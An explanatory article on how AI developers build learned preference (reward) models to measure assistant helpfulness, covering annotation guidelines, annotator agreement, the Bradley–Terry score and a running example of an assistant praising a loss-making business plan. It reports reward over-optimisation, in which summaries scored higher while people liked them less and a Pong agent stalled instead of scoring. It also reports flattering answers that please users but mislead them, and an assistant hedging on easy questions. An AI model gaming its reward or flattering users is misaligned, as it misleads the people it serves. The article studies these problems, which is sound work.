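# Measuring helpfulness with learned preference models in AI product development

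## What a learned preference model is and what it is for

A learned preference model takes a question and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how favourably people would judge that answer. Companies that build AI assistants train these models on large collections of human judgements. They use the scores to train the assistant, to choose between its answers and to help decide which version customers get. Engineers usually call the model a reward model when they use its scores for training.

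Teams need a learned preference model because software can count crashes and check sums, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. If someone asks an assistant how to get a landlord to fix a boiler, a template letter, a summary of tenants' rights and a question about the lease could all be good replies, and which one helps most depends on who is asking. Yet most people who see the replies side by side can say which they would prefer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to have its largest advantage over other techniques in such cases, where intuitions are easy to elicit and hard to formalise. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on the subject, that developers can train on a correct maths answer or a passing software test, and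 that they use preferences when there is no right answer.

A school exam has the same structure. The school wants its pupils to know chemistry, and that knowledge is the target quality, the property somebody wants before anyone has chosen how to measure it. Nobody can observe knowledge directly, so the school chooses a procedure, such as a two-hour paper with a marking scheme, and lets the result stand for knowledge. The choice of procedure is the operationalisation. The mark is the proxy, a measured quantity that stands for the target quality but can change when the target quality does not. A pupil who has drilled ten years of past papers may outscore one who understands more chemistry, and a school that depends on its marks has a reason to drill its pupils. Exams are still useful, but a rise in marks doesn't necessarily mean that pupils know more chemistry.

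To measure how helpful an AI assistant is, people judge its answers under written instructions. A preference model is a program that predicts those judgments, so a team can score millions of answers without asking the judges. Its predictions can differ from what the judges would have decided, which adds to any gap between their judgments and how helpful the answers actually are.

Learning a preference model introduces a second gap, but a simple hand-written scoring rule can match human judgments even less well. Researchers on automatic summarising had such a rule, ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording between a machine's summary and one that a person wrote. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described ROUGE as a rough proxy for quality and checked it against human judges. It picked the same summary as the judges about 57% of the time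 when the summaries came from their weaker models. On summaries from their best models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their learned model reached a modest 62%.

### From instructions to a score

Building a preference model starts with writing instructions for annotators, the people a company pays to judge answers. Annotators are a separate group from the product's users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI's InstructGPT project carried out the whole process. The team hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed guidance for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

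Next, annotators read prompts (the text that users type) and ranked four to nine answers to each one from OpenAI's models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, each a judgement of which of two answers is better. The team gathered rankings for roughly 33,000 prompts.

The InstructGPT team then trained a reward model to predict which answers annotators would prefer. They started with a language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, removed its final layer, and had it output one number instead of words. Training adjusts this model until the answers that annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers. A wider gap between two answers' numbers means a more confident prediction. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion in the largest assistant it helped train. The smaller size saved a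 good deal of computing, and the team had found that training larger reward models was unstable.

OpenAI used the score to improve the assistant, then had people check the result. Annotators compared the new assistant's answers with those of older models, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The share of comparisons that a system wins is its win rate. In case the gains reflected only the first group's tastes, OpenAI also recruited a second group of annotators who had produced none of the training data, and got much the same result.

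Teams often repeat this sequence because the assistant changes and its old answers stop being a good sample of what it now produces. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, retrained both the preference model and the assistant on fresh comparisons roughly every week for about five weeks. Without fresh judgements, a system can learn the wrong behaviour. In an earlier experiment with the video game Pong, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected judgements only at the start of training. This sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

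Because human judgements are expensive, many developers now give a language model the instructions, the question and two answers, and ask it to choose between them. In *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert reports that these machine judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on the tests researchers use to grade reward models. When a machine judge supplies the training data, the preference model learns what people prefer only indirectly, through the judge's choices.

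### What a team does with the score

The best-known use of a preference model is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program tries something and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-reward behaviour more probable. In a game, the reward can be the points scored. For an assistant, it is the preference model's score for each answer. This method saves human labelling because people don't have to score the answers themselves. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used in this stage of InstructGPT had no human labels.

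An algorithm of this kind will push the assistant towards whatever scores highest, and that may include text unlike anything the annotators judged, for which the predictions are worth little. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the assistant's answers far from those of the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the full reward for an answer is

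R = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here r is the preference model's score, p_new is the answer's probability under the assistant in training, p_start is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. For example, if β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.23 points, because the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. An answer whose probability has not changed loses nothing. The average of log(p_new/p_start) over the assistant's own answers is the KL divergence.

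According to the same paper, the penalty is meant to discourage the assistant from collapsing into one stock kind of answer and to keep its answers close to the sort the reward model was trained on. Over-optimisation occurred when the penalty was weak enough. As training went on, human judges liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more.

A team can also use the score to choose between candidate answers without changing the assistant. This method, called best-of-N, generates N answers to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried it with 4, 16 and 64 answers on a system that searched the web before replying. Best-of-64 needs no additional training, but the system must produce 64 answers to deliver one.

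People preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Part of the explanation may be specific to web search, since 64 attempts visit more pages than one, and the scoring happens after the system has seen what those pages contain. Combining the two methods added little. Bai and colleagues used best-of-N earlier in the process, usually with N at 16, to give their annotators better answers to compare.

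The third use is to choose between whole versions of a product. A team can run the current assistant and its intended replacement on the same prompts and compare their average scores without collecting new human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues selected versions of an intermediate model this way. The model's error in predicting the annotators' sample answers, a more conventional measure, began to rise after one pass through the training data, but further passes raised both the reward-model score and people's ratings, so the score was the better guide in this case. They also used the score for smaller decisions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for the best introductory text to put in front of prompts to GPT-3, the older model, and they used the reward-model score to pick the winner.

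Few people would release a product on that evidence alone. A more direct test is to have people talk to two versions at once and pick the better reply at each turn, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Another is the A/B test, in which developers randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do, such as how often they press a thumbs-down button or come back the next day. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is unlikely to have another cause.

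The term is now used loosely. Lambert uses it for cases where ChatGPT shows one user two answers side by side, though this is a comparison made by a user instead of an annotator. He also notes that Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

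### Where the method came from

The statistics behind learned preference models date from 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. The paper showed how to place things on a scale using only people's judgements of pairs. Thurstone meant the method for things that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of school work or opinions on disputed public issues. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed another version, in which every item has a hidden strength and the strengths of two items determine the odds that one is chosen over the other. Chess ratings work on a similar principle, and most reward models still use Bradley and Terry's version. Separately, the builders of search engines and recommender systems had long learned from clicks. Stiennon and colleagues trace their own reward model to that work on ranking, including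 a 2002 paper by Thorsten Joachims on training search engines with click data. They also mention that simple metrics can go wrong, giving the example of YouTube recommendations that promote click-bait.

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning in 2017. They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot specify or even demonstrate. In one experiment, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one 900 times in under an hour. The researchers used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent with comparisons. In 2020 OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons. In 2022 it used the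 method to train InstructGPT to handle nearly anything a customer might type, and its annotators preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 model a hundred times larger. Anthropic's paper on open-ended conversation appeared the following month.

### Five claims behind a higher score

A company that points to a higher preference score as evidence of a more helpful product is relying on a chain of five claims:

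1. The instructions describe the quality that the company wants.
2. The judges' choices follow the instructions.
3. One score can summarise those choices.
4. Raising the score makes real people prefer the product.
5. What people prefer is what helps them.

If any of these claims fails, the company can end up with a higher score but no better product. It is not obvious that the early projects satisfied even the first claim. Bai and colleagues left helpfulness undefined and let their crowdworkers interpret it, which is defensible, but it made the target whatever a fairly small group of Americans took the word to mean. OpenAI's annotators prioritized helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the reward model and the final test measured somewhat different things.

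Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Outsiders can seldom check whether the preference data behind a commercial product matches the company's written instructions. Lambert points out that companies keep their data private, and that the steps from written specification to data to finished behaviour are largely unaudited.

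The third claim relies heavily on a single number, which reflects an answer's accuracy, tone, length and format, as well as the annotator's culture and even the layout of the screen where they made the choice. If two annotators want opposite things from an answer, averaging their preferences may produce a score that suits neither of them.

Bai and colleagues attach two conditions to the fourth claim. They trusted the score to predict how often people would prefer the assistant, provided that those people resembled the crowdworkers and that the scores stayed within the range the team had checked. The first condition is hard to meet for a product with a broad public. Ouyang and colleagues add that their annotators had not written the prompts and so had to guess what the customer wanted.

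The last claim differs from the others because no number of comparisons can establish it. A comparison records which answer somebody chose. Someone has to find out separately whether the letter to the landlord got the boiler fixed. One of Anthropic's own test questions shows how the preferred answer might not be the more helpful one. The question was a request for help understanding how US presidential elections work, and the two answers were an admission of ignorance and a fluent explanation that gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The preference model strongly favoured the fluent one. People had written both answers, so they were unlike the machine-written text in the model's training data, which may be why it failed so badly. But plenty of readers would probably have made the same choice and come away with the wrong number.

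## Defining helpfulness and collecting judgements of it

Suppose a woman plans to leave her job and put £40,000 of savings into a business that delivers hot soup to offices by bicycle. She will charge £6 a bowl, but ingredients, packaging and riders' wages come to £7 according to her own figures, which are scattered over several pages. She would lose £1 on every sale. She pastes the plan into an AI assistant and writes: "I've worked on this for months. Tell me what's great about it."

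The assistant could warmly praise the menu, the gap in the market and the low-carbon delivery. Or it could mention those strengths briefly, point out that each bowl loses a pound, and ask whether offices would pay £8. A company that wants a helpful assistant has to decide which answer it prefers, then write instructions that lead annotators to the same choice. The first two of the five claims are that these instructions describe the quality the company wants and that the annotators' choices follow them.

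### What helpfulness is not

User satisfaction, engagement and obedience are close to helpfulness and easier to observe. Satisfaction is how pleased the woman is when she reads the reply, and praise would probably please her more than the candid answer. Engagement is how much she uses the product. Praise might bring her back tomorrow to design a logo, but the candid answer could also start a long conversation about prices. Obedience is whether the assistant followed her literal request, which was for praise.

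Measured benefit is how well the user does with the answer, such as whether she raises the price, finds a cheaper supplier or keeps her savings. This is closest to what most people mean by help, but to measure it, someone would have to follow her for a year and compare her with similar people who got a different answer. An annotator who has a few minutes to compare two answers can only estimate it.

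Helpfulness overlaps with all of these. An assistant that ignored requests would be useless, and a correct reply wouldn't help if it were so harsh that the user stopped reading. But a team makes a mistake when it treats one of the easier quantities as a measure of helpfulness as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues mention a commercial version of this problem. OpenAI's customers were often businesses building products for other people, and such a business may want a model that maximises the time users spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what the users want.

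### What developers wrote down

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI used the same criteria for InstructGPT. The Anthropic researchers wrote that a helpful assistant should make a clear, concise attempt at the task and ask for details it needs. Ideally, it would also redirect ill-informed requests. Their example is a person who asks how to build a website in assembly language, a laborious way of programming close to the machine's own instructions, and who would do better with another approach. In an appendix, they defined a helpful assistant more broadly, as one that always tries to do what is in people's best interests.

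The best answer to the soup seller depends on which of these lines an annotator applies. Making a clear attempt at the task favours praising her plan, while redirecting an ill-informed request or serving her best interests favours telling her about the pound. Requiring honesty doesn't quite settle which answer is better, because every sentence of the praise could be true and still leave her believing that the plan works. Askell and colleagues noticed that honesty can mean stating only true things or not giving the listener false beliefs, and that the two can conflict.

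Askell and colleagues also considered conflicts between honesty and harmlessness, as when honesty hurts someone's feelings. They argued that such a conflict is only superficial if helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all come down to that person's interests. That seems right, but it raises the question of what those interests are. The paper left open whether an assistant should go by people's preferences, the preferences they would have on reflection, or their well-being. It added that whoever deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how these criteria are defined.

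Ouyang and colleagues gave their annotators more detailed instructions. They defined a helpful output as one that followed the user's intention and helped the user solve the task, which included answering the question the user meant to ask. They told annotators to look for clear language, avoid rewarding rambling, and remember that "football" doesn't always mean the American game. An annotator has to guess the soup seller's intention. She may want to know whether the plan works, or she may already know its faults and want some encouragement before she tackles them.

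The order of priorities matters more here than the definitions. When OpenAI's annotators labelled training data, helpfulness came first, so an annotator who read her message literally could reasonably have chosen the praise. In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first, so the same annotator should have chosen the candid answer. The exception was an output that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside high-stakes areas such as loan applications, therapy and medical or legal advice. A person's life savings seem high-stakes, but the examples did not include business plans. In borderline cases, annotators asked themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

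The researchers used a different order in training because putting truthfulness and harmlessness first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They worried that it would then refuse innocent ones too. They also expected risks to vary between applications, so that a single rule about refusals would suit few of them.

A sensible instruction to annotators can have unintended effects. OpenAI told annotators to reward humility about uncertain claims, and its researchers suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density.

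Bai and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked their crowdworkers simply to pick the more helpful and honest response. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked collection. This avoids building one author's blind spots into a manual, but it also makes the second claim almost impossible to test. If one worker chooses the praise and another the candid answer, both have followed the instructions.

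The chip company NVIDIA has published some of the most detailed guidelines, along with the data annotators produced under them. For its first such dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators rated answers on five scales (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), using written criteria for every level. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added guidelines for choosing between two answers. Annotators had to consider instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, with earlier criteria outweighing later ones.

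Both replies to the soup seller name strengths, so both follow the instruction. The choice then depends on correctness. Annotators should mark down misleading or incomplete answers, so they should prefer the candid reply. If she had written "only the positives, please", only the praise would follow the instruction, and annotators should prefer it because instruction following comes first. If she had asked why the business will make money, her question would contain a false premise, and annotators should prefer the answer that challenges it. A few words in the request can therefore change which reply annotators should prefer for the same plan, and none of the four priorities concerns what happens to her afterwards.

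Developers have since published much longer documents about how their assistants should behave. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should help users, not flatter them, and be a firm sounding board when they ask for criticism of their ideas. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks for help that takes account of people's underlying goals and long-term well-being. It rules out flattery and white lies, except in writing that both sides know is a performance, such as a persuasive essay. An assistant under those rules could write the soup seller a glowing leaflet for her customers, but it couldn't tell her that the plan was sound.

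Both documents favour the candid answer more clearly than the early instructions did. But they describe how the assistant should behave, and annotators work from task instructions. If those instructions reward doing exactly what the user typed, a good public document will not improve the candid answer's ratings.

### How annotators make a judgement

A team has to choose its judges before collecting judgements. Ouyang and colleagues assessed applicants in four ways. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own labels. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing. A test like this removes some careful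 people who disagree with the researchers, as well as careless people.

Anthropic instead selected workers for the quality of their conversations. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with a high qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and they kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well and asked interesting questions would also be good judges of answers. They didn't filter workers by agreement with other judges. Twenty people is a small group to rely on for these judgements, although the team later hired others through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

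The annotation screens also differed. InstructGPT annotators read a customer's prompt and one answer at a time, rated each answer from 1 to 7 overall, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice. On a second page, they ranked all the answers. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, then excluded the tied pairs when training the reward model. They had initially also asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text.

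Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests, chose between two replies, and continued the conversation from the one they chose, producing about four comparisons per conversation. They also marked how strongly they preferred the reply. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Workers who write their own requests know what they meant. But someone who invents a business for a paid task has no savings at risk, and may be more easily pleased by a nice reply than someone who will be affected by the result.

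In the task that Wang and colleagues describe, NVIDIA's annotators made both kinds of judgement in one sitting. They first rated each answer from 0 to 4 on the five scales, then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and wrote a justification. The form had no option for a tie because the researchers wanted annotators to look closely at small differences. If two answers were otherwise equal, annotators chose the shorter one.

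The strengths had definitions as well. "Slightly better" was for minor differences in clarity or formatting between answers that were equally correct and followed instructions equally well. "Much better" was for cases where only one answer was correct. Annotators could also reject both answers. In one of the guidelines' examples, the user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco, and the answers are 8pm and 10pm. The correct time is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time, so there is no point in choosing the better answer.

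Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single judge, to save money. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each pair independently. They turned each judge's choice into a number from −3 to 3 and averaged the three numbers that were closest together. They removed the 10% of tasks on which even those three differed by more than two points. They also left out of training the 22% of remaining tasks whose average rounded to zero, usually because people had slight preferences in opposite directions. Together the two steps removed about 30% of the tasks.

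This makes the data cleaner, but it also affects which questions the preference model learns from. Suppose two annotators say that the candid answer to the soup seller is much better because it is more truthful, and two others say that the praise is much better because it is what she asked for. NVIDIA's procedure would discard the pair. The preference model would then have to generalize to such cases from examples on which people agreed.

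### Rating and comparing the same answers

A comparison shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. If the soup seller received two bad replies, a forced choice would still produce a winner, while ratings could give both a 1. *HelpSteer* also favoured ratings because they cost less to collect. Nine answers need nine ratings but 36 pairwise comparisons. Ranking, which InstructGPT's annotators used, avoids much of the cost of comparing each pair separately.

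Comparisons can show differences that a coarse rating scale misses. Because NVIDIA's annotators both rated and compared the same answers, Wang and colleagues could check how often this happens. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them (1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together). Yet when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Conversely, 7.4% of pairs had no overall preference although their ratings differed by at least one point, probably because annotators' choices cancelled out.

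The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks because the annotators had just rated both answers when they compared them, and most people would avoid preferring an answer they had just rated lower. Using separate groups of annotators for ratings and comparisons would give a better test. The 45.5% is harder to explain by a wish to be consistent, because that would push people towards calling equally rated answers equal, and the form required them to choose.

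Wang and colleagues trained preference models on helpfulness ratings, on comparisons and on both, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of questions where one of two answers is known to be better. A model trained on ratings scored 93.0, the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7, and one trained on ratings and then comparisons scored 93.7. These differences are small, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later project from largely the same team, describes RewardBench as no longer relevant for the best reward models. Top scores exceeded 95%, and some right answers had telltale formatting that a model could learn to recognise. So the experiment gives little reason to prefer one format, though a team that can afford both may gain a little.

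The ratings offer some evidence on the second claim. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the dataset that supplied them, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and only 0.06 with verbosity. Annotators seem to have treated a helpful answer as mostly a correct one, as their instructions intended, and to have given little credit for length. But the same person marked helpfulness and correctness, so a good overall impression could have raised both marks. Annotators could also mark correctness only as far as they could judge it, so one who missed the soup seller's lost pound would give the praise high marks for both.

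### How often judges agree

Annotators who follow the same instructions should often reach the same judgement. Published figures for agreement between annotators vary a good deal, partly because they measure different things.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | A second group, without the screening test | 77.3% |
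| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Annotators with each other, before filtering | κ = 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Annotators with each other, after filtering | κ = 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Annotators with each other, after filtering | κ = 0.890 |

A percentage needs a baseline. Two people who toss coins to choose between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the κ in the table, corrects for this:

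κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. If chance agreement is 50%, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives a κ of 0.26. NVIDIA used a weighted version of κ that counts large disagreements more heavily, so a gap of three steps on the scale counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

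Bai and colleagues called the 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and researchers poor. The figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with each other, so it can't show whether they were careless or consistently had different tastes from the researchers. The team's largest preference model, trained to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which may point to carelessness. A model that learns from thousands of choices can smooth out individual slips, so it may come closer to what the group generally prefers. But the model had first trained on public data from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, which could also have brought it closer to the researchers' tastes. The comparison used only about 320 examples, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative.

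Agreement between annotators is an uncertain guide to how well they judge. In the InstructGPT figures, the second group of annotators hadn't taken the screening test, yet they agreed with each other more often than the screened group did. The screening may have improved consistency less than one would expect, or the second group may have had easier material.

NVIDIA's high agreement figures were calculated after the researchers had filtered out disagreements. Before filtering, κ was 0.489, which Wang and colleagues describe as moderate. Keeping the three closest judgements for each task and dropping tasks with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping tasks with no overall preference raised it to 0.878. Some of that increase would happen even with random judgements. If five people toss coins to choose between two answers, at least three of them must agree, so keeping only those three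 produces perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's scale, which has more than two options, but filtering still raises agreement.

The figure for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after the same kind of filtering. It is good evidence that the remaining data are consistent, which is what someone training a model on them needs to know. The unfiltered 0.489 is the better guide to whether people share an idea of helpfulness.

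### When judges agree and are wrong

Suppose ten people submit business plans to an assistant and ask what is great about them. Eight of the plans lose money on every sale. Three annotators choose between praise and a candid answer for each plan, with the praise on the left in half of the comparisons. All three choose the praise for nine of the plans, and two of the three choose it for the tenth.

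Each of the ten plans gives three pairs of annotators, and 28 of the 30 pairs agree. That is 93%, well above any percentage in the table. With chance agreement at 50%, κ is 0.87, close to NVIDIA's filtered figures. An accountant then reads the plans and finds that eight lose money and two are sound. The candid answer was more helpful for the eight, and the praise was fine for the two. The majority was therefore right about two of the ten plans, and a preference model that predicted the annotators perfectly would be right about the same two.

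The annotators weren't careless, but they all read the plans at the same speed, none of them added up the costs, and the praise was pleasant to read. Hiring 30 more annotators to work the same way would only make the wrong result look more certain.

In measurement research, a procedure's reliability is its consistency, and its validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this distinction to computer systems meant to measure things that can't be observed directly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about language models as judges, links unreliability to random error and invalidity to systematic error. The ten plans produced judgements that were reliable but not valid.

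Disagreement among annotators and agreement on the wrong answer need different remedies. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that when a measure of bias in language software fails because it is unreliable, the idea behind it may be sound and only the execution may need work. If annotators disagree because the instructions are vague or they are tired, a team can rewrite the instructions, train people better or use more annotators. If annotators agree on the wrong answer, the team has to change what they look for, for example by giving them time to check the sums or by hiring accountants.

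Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven parts, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises. Several apply directly to judgements of helpfulness. Content validity is whether the procedure covers everything that matters about the quality. NVIDIA's four priorities do fairly well for a question about photosynthesis, one of the examples in its guidelines. They do less well for a decision about someone's savings, because they leave out consequences. Convergent validity is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. The 0.90 correlation between ratings and comparisons is only weak evidence of this, because both came from the same people at the same time.

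Discriminant validity concerns what else a measurement captures. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favoured the answer they read last. The choice of contractor may also affect how strong a recorded preference is. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used one company for general, science and coding questions and another for questions in languages other than English. The first company's annotators tended to call an answer clearly better, while the second's more often gave slight preferences. The researchers thought the companies might train annotators differently, but also that the second set of questions might have been easier.

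Predictive validity matters most for the soup seller. Valid judgements should predict other things that helpfulness ought to affect, such as whether people solve their problems. Agreement figures don't measure this.

### Whose judgement it is

Everyone involved in collecting preferences influences them, and Ouyang and colleagues were unusually frank about this. Their annotators made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and most of those customers had come through a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees and their contacts. The researchers said they weren't claiming that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

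Nineteen of the annotators answered an anonymous survey. Most were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, while Americans made up 17%. Their idea of a polite way to deliver bad news may differ from that of people from other backgrounds.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well one group's preferences carried over to another by dividing their annotators into five groups, training reward models on four, and testing them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, so the models weren't merely learning the habits of particular people. But all five groups were hired through the same process and given the same instructions, so the test can't show how well the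 models would predict the choices of people hired or instructed differently. It also doesn't address whether averaging preferences is fair when people want different things.

HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages. They could search the internet to check facts but couldn't use language models. Coding specialists also checked whether programs had enough comments and followed established style, which general annotators would struggle to do.

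After filtering, the specialists agreed with each other about as much as the general annotators did (κ was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions). The filtering probably evened out any differences. The main reason to hire specialists is that they can spot mistakes everyone else would miss in the same way, an advantage that agreement figures don't measure.

An expert is also a different person from the user. An accountant would notice that the soup loses a pound a bowl, which the woman has missed, and would probably choose the candid answer. But the accountant doesn't know whether she has already seen the problem, could afford to lose £40,000, or has a meeting with her bank in the morning, all of which she knows herself.

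## Turning many judgements into one score

Annotators make tens of thousands of separate choices, each by one person between two answers to one prompt. The third claim is that a single score for each answer can summarise these choices. Most teams get that score from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The model gives the probability that people will choose answer A over answer B:

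P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores, and e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, and it turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose the candid reply to the soup seller scores 3 and the praise scores 2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that people will choose the candid reply 73% of the time. If the candid reply scored 4, the gap would be 2 and the prediction would be 88%. If the scores were equal, the model would predict an even split. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the gap stays the same.

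Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. For each comparison, the program calculates a loss, which is a penalty for predicting badly:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, so the largest corrections come from pairs where the model scored the rejected answer much higher. Disagreement between annotators keeps the gap between scores from growing without limit. If 73% of them choose the candid reply, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss, because a wider gap would add more loss on the other 27% of judgements than it removed on the 73%.

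In the usual design, which Lambert sets out in his textbook, the score comes from a language model with a small added layer called a linear head. A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a long list of numbers for each one, called a hidden state, which it normally uses to predict the next token. The linear head multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to give the score. By that token, the model has processed the whole prompt and answer.

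Lambert adds that developers usually train on the comparisons only once, to stop the model from fitting the quirks of its training data. InstructGPT's rankings increased that risk because each one supplied many comparisons of the same few answers. The team therefore processed all the comparisons from a prompt together instead of shuffling them in with those from other prompts.

### What the score does not measure

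The scores have no fixed zero. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all the answers to a prompt doesn't change any prediction. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. If both replies to the soup seller were useless, the better one could still score 4.

The score also has no unit of helpfulness. The gap between two answers' scores measures how lopsided a vote between them would be, not how much better one of them is. Suppose two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, and 95% of annotators choose the correct one. The gap is 2.9. Now suppose one of two answers about a medicine warns of a dangerous interaction, but only 60% of annotators choose it because the others don't see why the warning matters. The gap is 0.4, about a seventh of the gap for the spelling mistake.

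Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer. This information might help, but according to Lambert most teams keep only the choice of answer. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained its Llama 2 models, by requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when annotators had a stronger preference. It dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after the improvements diminished.

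A team could also add a different amount to the scores for each prompt without changing how well they fit the comparisons, because annotators only compare replies to the same prompt. For example, two replies about soup could score 3 and 2 or 13 and 12, while two replies about a boiler stayed at 5 and 4.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Some uses of the score depend on comparisons that no annotator has made. For example, a team may want to keep the best 30% of a large pool of prompts and answers as training examples for its next assistant. It then has to decide whether to keep a good answer about soup over a good answer about boilers.

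In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models make that decision. They trained small models on 6,667 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2. Some models learned only which answer annotators had preferred, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while others learned to predict each answer's helpfulness rating. The researchers trained each kind five times from different random starting points. Every model then scored four answers to each of 378 prompts from the original HelpSteer data, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 30% of the whole pool. They judged each model by the average rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators had given the kept answers.

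| Model size | Trained on | Accuracy within a prompt | Average rating of kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
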